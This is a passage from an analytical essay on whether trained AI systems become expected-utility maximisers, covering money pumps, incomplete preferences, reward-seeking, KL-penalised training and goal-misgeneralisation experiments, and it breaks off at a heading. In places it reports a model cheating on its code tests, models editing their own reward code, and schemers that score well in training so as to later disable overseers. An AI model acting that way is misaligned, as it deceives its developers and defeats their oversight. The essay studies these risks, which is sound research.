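Foresight is a better defence. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can work backwards from the last one. She would pay to swap onion for mushroom, so trading her pineapple for onion would leave her with mushroom in the end. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she refuses the onion. She has paid one cent for a slice she prefers to her first one.

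But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a pump that works on people who reason like this. In a pizza version, the seller offers her an onion slice for a cent. If she declines, he offers her a pineapple slice for free, and if she declines that too, she can have either mushroom or onion for free. At the last step she would take mushroom, so at the second step she would take pineapple, which she prefers to mushroom. At the first step she therefore pays the cent for onion, which she prefers to pineapple, although she could have had onion for free by declining twice. Cyclic preferences can therefore cost an agent money even if it knows every offer in advance.

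Yudkowsky's pump for the independence axiom uses a variant of Allais's problem. Someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. He shows her a switch set to A and says he will toss a coin. If it lands heads, she gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, A gives her a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, A now gives her $1 million for certain, so she pays another cent to move the switch back. Compared with leaving the switch alone, she loses one cent if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails.

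A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. It exploits inconsistent beliefs, whereas a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.7. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost her $1.30 and exactly one pays out, so she loses 30 cents. If her probabilities added up to 0.9, she would sell both tickets for 90 cents and then pay out a dollar. She is safe from this kind of loss only if her probabilities add up to 1.

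Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, considers an agent that won't accept any chance, however small, of some disaster. It will pay a cent to avoid a risk of 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. This may be foolish, but it isn't a sure loss, because each payment buys a little safety. Bales suggests either dropping continuity, since formal models of choice exist without it, or keeping it as a simplifying assumption.

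### Preferences with gaps

The dispute has centred on the remaining axiom, completeness. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), examined the theorems that writers on AI cite for the first step of the argument and found that none supports that step. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms to utility functions and aren't about losses. Dutch book arguments restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky takes to be the real argument, does concern losses. It applies to rules for choosing actions based on observations. A rule is dominated if another does better in some circumstances and worse in none, and it is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of positive probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

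Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. Thornley's example is someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it to the album. If she still has no preference, her preferences are incomplete. No utility function can represent them, because the egg and the egg with a dollar would both need the same utility as the album, even though she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

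She also seems vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She has no preference against swapping them for the album, so she does. For the same reason, she then swaps the album for the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar poorer than when she started.

Thornley answers that she can follow a rule of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. She doesn't consider the album worse than what she started with. The rule also hasn't made her act against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg to the album.

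Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against her preferences, provided that she knows which trades are coming, can work backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she has given up A and must now choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because she prefers A to B. This would make her act against her preferences only if she also preferred B to C. But then she would prefer A to both, and would not have given it up for a choice between them.

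The researcher John Wentworth had proposed trading only for something strictly better than what one has. Thornley points out that this rule can make her miss a gain. Suppose she has only the egg, and can swap it for the album and then the album for the egg and a dollar. Under Wentworth's rule she refuses the first swap and misses the dollar. As worded, Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this either, because she hasn't yet turned anything down when she decides to keep the egg. To be safe, she would have to compare whole plans at the start, discard any plan whose result she likes less than another's, and stick to one of the rest. With transitive preferences and no uncertainty, this still never requires her to choose something she likes less than an available alternative.

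### Replies to Thornley

Many commenters objected to Thornley's title. One compared it to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions can fail. This is a fair complaint about the wording, but it doesn't provide a theorem showing that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to a sure loss.

Yudkowsky replied that he could use any gap as a step in a money pump, because someone with no preference won't object to a swap. That would work on an agent that accepts every swap it doesn't dislike, but Thornley's agent refuses the last one. Yudkowsky then compared the example to a rock, which can't lose anything because it doesn't want anything, and asked for a powerful agent that breaks the axioms without suffering such losses. Thornley answered that we can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences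 complete, and that an agent with gaps can be as powerful as we like, but he didn't describe a realistic one. Another commenter suggested candidates, including a system that would need too many resources to compare everything with everything, and one that takes a default action whenever a situation is too unlike its training.

Others asked why such an agent would leave the gap open. If a lot depends on the choice between the egg and the album, a capable agent could work out which it values more. More thought would probably close gaps that come from not having thought enough. It is less clear that it would close every gap, and Thornley's rule removes one reason for trying.

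Charlie Steiner argued that an agent's preferences may be incomplete internally while its behaviour looks complete. Once it has chosen the egg over the album, it will act as if it values the egg at least as much. Thornley agreed that after enough varied choices the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but said that this might take a very long time or never happen. For instance, an agent that has chosen the egg over the album must refuse to trade the egg for a damaged album, but it might accept or refuse a trade for the album plus a dollar. Two copies of the same agent with different histories could also make opposite choices from the same options, so an observer who didn't know their histories couldn't predict both copies' choices from one utility function.

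The rule had to change to handle uncertainty. Suppose the agent turns down $10 for a 99% chance of $100, is unlucky, and gets nothing. If someone then offers it $9, the original rule forbids it from accepting, because it likes $9 less than the $10 it turned down. After a commenter raised this kind of case, Thornley restricted the rule to situations where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

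He also came to doubt that AI systems will know in advance which trades they will face. This matters for an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. It might pick C over A, then pay a cent to move up to B and another to move up to A. With foresight, it would see that choosing C leads to A minus two cents, and would take A at once. Without foresight, it loses the two cents, so Thornley allowed that advanced systems might be under some pressure to have transitive preferences. Ignorance of future trades can also hurt maximisers, which may turn down a good offer because they wrongly expect a better one.

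Gustafsson's argument for completeness relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on options the agent has already given up. On this principle, a person holding the album does nothing irrational when she swaps it for the egg alone. Since the two swaps together are irrational, Gustafsson concludes that the first one was the mistake and, more generally, that an agent should never give up an option for a later choice that might leave her with a worse version of it. Using this requirement, he builds a pump in which the agent has to take every losing step, so his argument doesn't depend on her happening to make the wrong swap.

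One commenter found Gustafsson's requirement too strict. Suppose someone has no preference between apples and bananas, and can either take a good banana now or wait and then choose between an apple and a slightly worse banana. The requirement obliges her to take the good banana now, although she could reasonably wait and take the apple.

Thornley's main objection is that separability can be used to predict what AI systems do only if it is true of them, not just a standard of rationality. It is false of any system that follows his rule. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* (2024) makes the same point about money pumps in general, including those aimed at agents with foresight. A system that can keep a record of the options it has turned down can take them into account when it chooses. The record takes up memory, but this matters little compared with the losses it prevents.

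Thornley seems to be right that the published theorems don't rule out a capable agent with incomplete preferences. If he is, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms are also in doubt, because they all assume completeness. Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness does succeed when the aim is only to model behaviour, since he treats preferences as dispositions to choose. Even an agent with incomplete but otherwise orderly preferences acts roughly as if it had several utility functions and preferred one option to another only when every function ranked it higher. Some theorists develop this idea into models of an agent as a committee of subagents.

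### Agents that stick to their plans

Memory can also protect an agent that violates independence. Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent must obey independence if it always carries out its plans and, at every point, chooses by looking only at what can still happen. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) points out that the first condition is enough to prevent money pumps, so an agent can drop the second, violate independence and still avoid them.

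The person with the switch could stick to her plan. She pays a cent to move the switch to B before the toss, and if the coin lands tails, she leaves it there even though she would now rather have the certain million. She has paid only one cent and got the gamble she wanted when she made the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. Alternatively, she could foresee that she would switch back after tails, and so never pay the first cent. That also keeps her money safe, but she ends up with a gamble she liked less at the start, and she might well pay a cent for a padlock to keep the switch at B.

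Resolute choice has a drawback that Thornley's rule doesn't, because it can require a person to do something she would rather not do. The person with the egg and the album never has to do this, but the resolute person has to turn down a certain million when she would prefer to take it, because of what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice. The essay compares it to keeping a commitment that was worth making but has become inconvenient. People plainly keep such commitments sometimes, so we can't assume that a capable machine never would.

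The researcher Scott Garrabrant, whose comment on the 2022 forum question Bales cites, thinks that utility theory goes wrong at this step. Yudkowsky's example assumes that after seeing tails, the person considers only her chances from then on. Garrabrant argues that an agent that would approve of its own way of deciding still cares about the possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Such an agent, which theorists call updateless, chooses a policy for all the observations it might make and then follows it. As far as Garrabrant knows, every argument for utility assumes that an agent stops caring about the possibilities it has ruled out. He therefore considers expected-utility theory a mistake even as an ideal.

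A standard puzzle shows why someone might want to be updateless. A driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts, reliably, that she will pay him $100 when they arrive. Once in town, she has nothing to gain by paying, so she won't pay if she considers only what can still happen. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert. She survives if she instead sticks to the policy that was best at the outset, which is to pay on arrival.

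Garrabrant's objection weakens the money-pump argument for independence, but it doesn't show that capable agents will violate the axiom. An updateless agent could still choose the policy with the highest expected utility, calculated before it observes anything. But it might not look like a maximiser to an observer who saw only its later choices, because some of those choices would depend on events that never happened.

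### The pressure to be consistent

Shah uses the example of a twitching robot to show that a maximiser need not pursue goals, and he applies the same point to highly intelligent systems. He imagines a system that predicts the future very accurately and knows how to change it, but always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. He says nobody would build such a system, but that this is a fact about what people build and doesn't follow from the axioms.

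Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the question is what is likely, not what is logically possible. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits what a system does, but the system's internal preferences may still conflict. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

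Grace gives the example of an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes that justified the higher price. The program might have wanted exactly this sequence, but more probably it wants to save money and get a good membership, and weights these aims differently in different comparisons. If so, the program and its makers both have a reason to change how it weights them. Competition from more consistent programs could also bring about this change.

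Grace also expects the changes to make a system more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. Suppose a system sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes as worth fifteen. If something makes it more consistent, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting an elaborate sequence of red and blue purchases for its own sake. With a consistent rate, it will waste less and get more of what it already wanted.

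This is a good answer to the claim that coherence arguments have no implications for behaviour. But Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, since nobody knows how strong the pressure is. She notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made people consistent about Allais's problem. It isn't clear that the arguments apply to a system with no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. She also leaves open whether an inconsistent agent should, by its own standards, want to become consistent.

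Bales gives a reason why a competent agent might not maximise expected utility. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. A successor with consistent preferences could not have all three of these. It might prefer A to C, for example, and would then pay to get A instead of C. The original system would regard this as paying to make things worse.

He also doubts that immunity to money pumps is worth much. An agent loses money to a pump only if somebody knows about its inconsistent preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer, or if the same series of choices arises by chance. Fraudsters and better-informed investors can take money even from a perfectly consistent agent. An AI developer might therefore gain more by improving a system's understanding of the stock market than by removing its last inconsistencies. Calculating expected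 utilities over a detailed description of the world is also computationally intractable, although a system could use a coarser description or an approximation.

Some successful organisations tolerate inconsistency. On a three-person company board, two members may prefer plan X to Y, two may prefer Y to Z, and two may prefer Z to X, even if each member's preferences are consistent. The board's majority votes then form a cycle, yet companies in very competitive markets still make decisions this way. Bales also mentions evidence that many animals come closer to obeying the axioms than people do, perhaps because people have more detailed preferences, which can conflict in more ways. He doesn't treat either point as decisive.

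Bales accepts a weaker version of the argument, that making AI systems more capable will probably also make them harder to exploit, particularly in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. The owners of a trading program will notice if it loses money in the same way every day, but they probably won't notice an inconsistency that might show up once in a million years. How close this brings a system to maximising expected utility depends on what the system does and who is trying to exploit it.

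### What the theorems establish

Even if a system were under strong pressure to be consistent, we could predict little about its behaviour without knowing what it cared about. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, like the victim of a money pump, but she wasn't exploited, because she wanted a few days in Paris. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz generalises the problem in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022). Money pumps need the same outcome to occur at several points in a series of choices, and that may never happen if we describe outcomes finely enough to include everything a person cares about.

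Schwarz suggests a repair that starts with someone who cares only about having as much money as possible. A decision rule that leads her to accept a sure loss is a bad rule for her. If one decision rule is correct for everybody, whatever they want, we can reject any rule that fails in her case. Maximising expected utility is plausibly the simplest rule that passes this test. Schwarz presents this as a sketch with many details missing. The argument is about how people should choose, so someone could accept all of it without expecting any actual person or machine to choose that way.

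Yudkowsky's most convincing example also starts from a known goal. A hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one person and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more people by buying the machine instead. Once he can't save more lives by moving money, he will be acting as if he put a single price on a life, apart from complications with options that cost more than he has left. He need not have that price in mind, and the reasoning doesn't show that he must want to save lives.

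The theorems set a standard for an agent's choices, and money pumps show how an agent could lose money by departing from it in certain ways. Neither determines which systems training will produce. To predict that an AI system will seize resources, for example, we would need to know that its utility function is something like one point for every game of chess it ever wins, anywhere and without limit, rather than one point for each twitch. Bales suggests looking for this information in current training methods, assuming that future methods will be recognisably derived from them.

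## Does training select for maximisers?

Reinforcement learning gives the maximiser model its strongest theoretical support. The training algorithm adjusts a network to raise its expected return, the average total reward it collects. In every situation it reaches during training, a policy with the highest possible expected return takes an action with the highest expected return available. It therefore behaves there exactly like an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is the return. Engineers write down the reward before training starts, so nobody has to invent this utility function afterwards to fit the behaviour, as with the twitching robot.

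Real policies fall short of this ideal. A policy that collects 95% of the available reward may lose the rest through occasional mistakes or by consistently violating the independence axiom. Even a perfect policy could do anything in a room it never enters during training. And a table that lists the best action for every training situation would be optimal without weighing any outcomes. To predict what a network will do in new conditions, we need to know what kind of computation training tends to produce and what goal, if any, it serves.

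### Habits or search

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why training might produce a mesa-optimiser, a network that itself searches for options that score well on some objective. The main one is that search can handle varied situations. A chess program can't store a good reply to every position, but it can look ahead from a position it has never seen. If training covers many different tasks, tuning a separate behaviour for each takes a lot of training, and one search procedure may work for all of them. Training also often favours simple solutions, and search can be compact. The rules of chess and the definition of checkmate take up far less room than a list of good moves.

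Other considerations favour habits. Search takes many steps, so limits on computing time make it less likely to be learned. Engineers may build search in by hand, as they did in the Go program AlphaGo, which makes learned search less useful. Gradient descent also has to reach the search algorithm through small changes that each improve the score, and a partly formed planner may not improve it. Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments in which networks did learn optimisation algorithms, but in 2019 they described the conditions that lead to this as very poorly understood.

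### Is reward the goal?

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against the obvious assumption that if a network acquires a goal, that goal will be reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

Suppose a person trains a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot's recent actions more likely in similar situations, and so strengthens whatever led to them, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Training doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because they played no part in those actions. Once the robot works out what the button does, it could press the button itself. But it would judge this plan by its current motives, and it would leave the button alone because pressing it would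 make the robot care about buttons instead of rubbish. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason.

Turner argues that even if training selects the networks that earn the most reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish going into the bin here, or redness in the maze where every door was red. He also considers theorems which guarantee that certain algorithms will find the optimal policy. Such an algorithm passes the value of a very rewarding state back, step by step, to every state from which the agent could reach it. A person who learned this way would cross the world to take a rewarding drug that she had never tried. The guarantee holds for an agent that learns from experience only if it tries everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

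The essay covers policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. An agent designed to predict the reward from each plan and pick the highest does have reward as its goal. Language models are a harder case because they are trained on text about reward before reward training begins. Turner later accepted that this weakens his argument, since training can strengthen reasoning about reward if a model already does it.

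Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agrees that trained systems don't by definition seek reward, but considers some forms of reward-seeking very likely. His example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes cheated on the tests for its code. Turner thinks this is a different phenomenon. A model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to pass, and may not be seeking the reward that follows. When Anthropic researchers trained a model to game a series of easier tasks and then let it edit the program that computed its own reward, the model edited it in well under 1% of trials. That supports Turner, though the result may be due to other training that taught the model not to tamper with code.

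If Turner is right, a trained network has many dispositions, each of which led to reward in particular situations. The training algorithm tends to remove inconsistent trade-offs between them if these reduce reward during training, but it doesn't correct inconsistencies that appear only in situations outside training.

### Reward with a penalty

Developers often train language models on an objective that rewards good answers but penalises the model for drifting away from its starting version. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without this penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward. In practice, models trained without it become less fluent and repeat themselves.

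Let π₀(x) be the probability that the starting model gives to a text x, π(x) the probability under the trained model, and r(x) the reward. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x)).

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

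π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β ln Z. If we put this in place of r(x), the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π*(x)).

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum is the divergence between π and π*, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

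Suppose a model can give two answers, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0, and the starting model gives A 10% of the time. If β is 0.5, the weights are 0.1 × e² = 0.74 for A and 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 for B. The best policy under the penalty therefore gives A only 45% of the time, whereas a maximiser of expected reward would always give A. If β is 0.1, the figure rises to 99.96%. When the starting probabilities are equal, the formula is the logit model of noisy choice, with β as the size of the noise. But this randomness is optimal under the objective, so more training would not remove it.

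The policy maximises J, but J is not the expected value of a fixed utility function over texts. Korbak and colleagues show that we can write J as an expected reward only if the reward for each text includes the term −β ln π(x), which shrinks as the model becomes more likely to produce that text. They prefer to think of training as updating the starting model on evidence about which texts are good. We could even get the same policy without further training, using a procedure that doesn't pursue reward. In the example with β = 0.5, we would draw answers from the starting model and keep every A but only 13.5% of the Bs.

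The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion and the network could represent π* exactly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that using an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. With a very weak penalty and long training, a model could come close to maximising reward on its training tasks.

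### Predicting the next word

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models can't be maximisers at all, because picking the likeliest continuation of a text is a different task from picking the best action. Suppose a model spreads its probability over four rankings of the options A, B and C:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
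| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

If the model has to choose between A and B, it gives A a probability of 0.6, because A comes before B in the first and third rankings. It also gives B a probability of 0.6 against C, and C a probability of 0.6 against A. If it always outputs the likelier answer, its choices form a cycle, for the same reason that a company board's majority votes can, and a seller can repeatedly charge it to trade around that cycle. If it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, its choices will be inconsistent even more often.

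Goldstein constructs a Dutch book in a similar way. A and B are now events that can't both happen, and the model is unsure which of three views is correct:

| View | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (probability 0.4) | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second (probability 0.3) | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third (probability 0.3) | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Its likeliest answers are 30% for A, 40% for B, and 30% for "A or B", because two of the views give that last figure. So it will pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A happens and $40 for a similar ticket on B, and sell a ticket on "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty could average the three views and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which are consistent.

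Both examples assume that the model answers each question in a fresh conversation. Within one conversation it can read its earlier answers and stick to them, so Goldstein allows that each conversation might produce its own coherent agent. A model could also avoid the problem by being certain of one ranking, but training it to predict text discourages this, because people write different things. *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* illustrates the point with chess. A language model trained on records of games is scored on how well it predicts each player's moves, whether the player wins or loses, so to score well on beginners' games it must predict their blunders.

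Goldstein mentions in a footnote that models are later trained by reward, and treats this as irrelevant to his argument. But the obstacle he describes comes from the prediction objective. The architecture can put nearly all its probability on one answer, and training by reward pushes it in that direction. Suppose developers train his first model with a reward of 2 for choosing A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and a penalty with β = 1. By the formula above, its probability of choosing A over C rises from 0.4 to 0.83, and its probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C each rise from 0.6 to 0.80. The more likely answers no longer form a cycle. With β = 10, the model would still choose C over A 55% of the time, so the cycle would remain.

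The argument therefore works well against pure predictors but not against every system that starts as one. It may still apply to choices that the reward never affected. Andrews reports that language models' violations of rationality respond to intervention, and cites work that found smaller violations in later generations of models, which would be surprising if the architecture determined them.

### World models

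An agent needs probabilities for the outcomes of its actions to calculate expected utilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have learned something equivalent to these probabilities. They assume none of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

The agent in the theorem receives a goal as an instruction, for example to repair a machine or else find an engineer. A goal can require up to n steps in order. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An observer who sees only what the agent does when given various goals can work out P with an error of at most

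√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0, the error is at most 0.1 for an agent that can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.05 for one that can handle 201.

The proof makes the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with a probability that the observer doesn't know. The observer has the agent choose, with its first move, whether it will succeed if the door opens at most k times in 100 pulls or if it opens more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 70, the lever must work about 70% of the time.

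Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The estimates became more accurate as agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow for. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and requires competence only at goals that combine two subgoals. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had already proved in 2024 that an agent must have learned what causes what if it adapts well to enough changes in its environment, rather than in its goal.

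A world model gives the probabilities of outcomes but not their utilities. In the theorem, whoever sets the goal supplies the values, and the same agent would break the machine as competently as it repairs it if given that goal. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it in any particular way. Some agents don't even need that information. An agent that cares only about the very next step can choose perfectly while its choices put no useful limit on P. Still, the theorems make it easier to believe that a broadly capable network could calculate expected utilities, because it would already have the probabilities.

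### Same behaviour, different motives

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen examines which motives could survive training. He treats a network's decisions as the result of many "cognitive patterns", each of which promotes certain actions in certain contexts. A pattern gains influence if the actions it promotes cause training to strengthen it.

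In Mallen's simplified picture, three kinds of system can all earn the maximum reward in training. Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or want to keep their influence once they are in use. Schemers want something longer-term, such as a large number of paperclips, and score well so that they can get it later. Kludges have a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing a reward model, weighted in a way that happens to earn the maximum reward. A fitness-seeker or schemer might also be close to an expected-utility maximiser in new situations, though Mallen notes that a schemer's goals can vary with context. A kludge could be a maximiser in training but not elsewhere.

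*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) explains why this matters. A system that wants long-term power may disable its overseers when it gets the chance, whereas a kludge that cheats on tests is unlikely to carry out a competent plan of a kind that never came up in training.

Mallen's reasons for expecting one kind or another resemble those of Hubinger and colleagues. Whenever a model has no habit suited to a new kind of task but can predict what would score well, training strengthens the more general motive. General motives may also take fewer parameters to store. But habits are faster, and developers may use so few kinds of reward that one motive for each is enough. Mallen also doubts that training will reach the optimum. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have scored higher, so they stay closer to the starting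 model.

The penalised policy shows roughly how much the starting point matters. Suppose a model reasons about how to get reward in 1% of its answers and only about the task in the other 99%. If both kinds of answer earn the same reward, the best policy under the penalty keeps the share at 1%. If reasoning about reward earns one extra point and β is 0.2, the share rises to 60%.

Two toy models from 2026 explore these effects further. In *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety makes it dominate even if it starts very rare. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that thinking explicitly about reward might help a model discover better strategies, so that reward-seeking improves faster than other motives. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* focuses more on the strategies a model tries early, which can become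 more common at the expense of equally good ones. Both models are mathematical sketches, and how well they describe the training of large models depends on quantities nobody has measured, such as how much learning to seek reward in one task carries over to another.

Mallen thinks his model is most useful in the short to medium term. It leaves out AI systems reflecting on their own motives or passing ideas to one another, which he thinks may turn out to be the main influence on those motives. Reflection could make a system more consistent than training did. He argues that selection on behaviour favours consistency only in the situations that come up in training, testing and use, so a developer can compete without building a system that is consistent everywhere.

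## What has been found inside small trained networks

Researchers can't tell from theory alone whether a trained network will rely on habits or on search, or which goal it will end up with, so they have studied networks trained to play simple games. They know exactly what these networks were rewarded for, and they can rearrange a game to separate goals that coincided during training. They can also change numbers inside a network and see how its play changes.

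### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what earned reward. Hubinger and colleagues had imagined the same failure in their maze with red doors.

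An agent that runs to the right picks up many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of the altered levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A little variety in training greatly reduces the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough to make an agent go for coins anywhere. But developers can only add the right variety if they have noticed what is ambiguous in the training.

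Running to the wrong place is no evidence against the maximiser model, since an agent could be maximising how far right it gets. A further, more informative experiment by Langosco and colleagues used agents with an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward, as in the actor-critic model of animal learning. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, even when this took the agent away from the wall that the critic had learned to value.

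Someone who read the critic's estimates as the agent's utilities would wrongly predict that the agent would stop at the wall. The mismatch can arise because the critic only guides training, and the actor doesn't use it during play. Finding a signal that looks like value inside a network doesn't show that the network acts on it. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex.

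### Cheese or corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one trained only on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese could be anywhere, this network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

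The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which affected the agent's choice even after allowing for the number of steps along the path. The mazes have no loops, so the number of steps alone determines how long the agent needs to reach the cheese. If the agent weighed a fixed value for cheese against the time needed to reach it, the straight-line distance would not affect its choice.

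Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several context-dependent goals, and that nearby cheese activates one of them. This fits shard theory, which models an agent as a collection of such influences. The behaviour alone is weaker evidence for multiple goals than it seems, because a single utility function that valued both the cheese and the corner would also send the agent to different places in different mazes. A network that estimated distances poorly might also use straight-line distance as a rough guide to path length.

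As the network processes a picture of the maze, it computes grids of numbers called channels. Each number, called an activation, corresponds to a place in the maze. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in total. In 11 of these channels, high activations marked the position of the cheese.

The researchers replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. They could often draw the agent to a chosen spot, past the real cheese, by setting a single activation to a high value. This edit worked best for spots near the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track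 the cheese in ways that the researchers didn't find.

They also computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese. They did a similar calculation for the corner, and adding the result made the agent more likely to go there. Doing both at once had both effects, which is better evidence for two separate goals than the agent's unmodified behaviour is. But adding the cheese difference didn't make the agent more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it less likely to go to the corner, so these are not simply the weights that the network gives to its two goals. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have changed whether the network detected the cheese rather than how much it valued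 it.

### Plans in Sokoban

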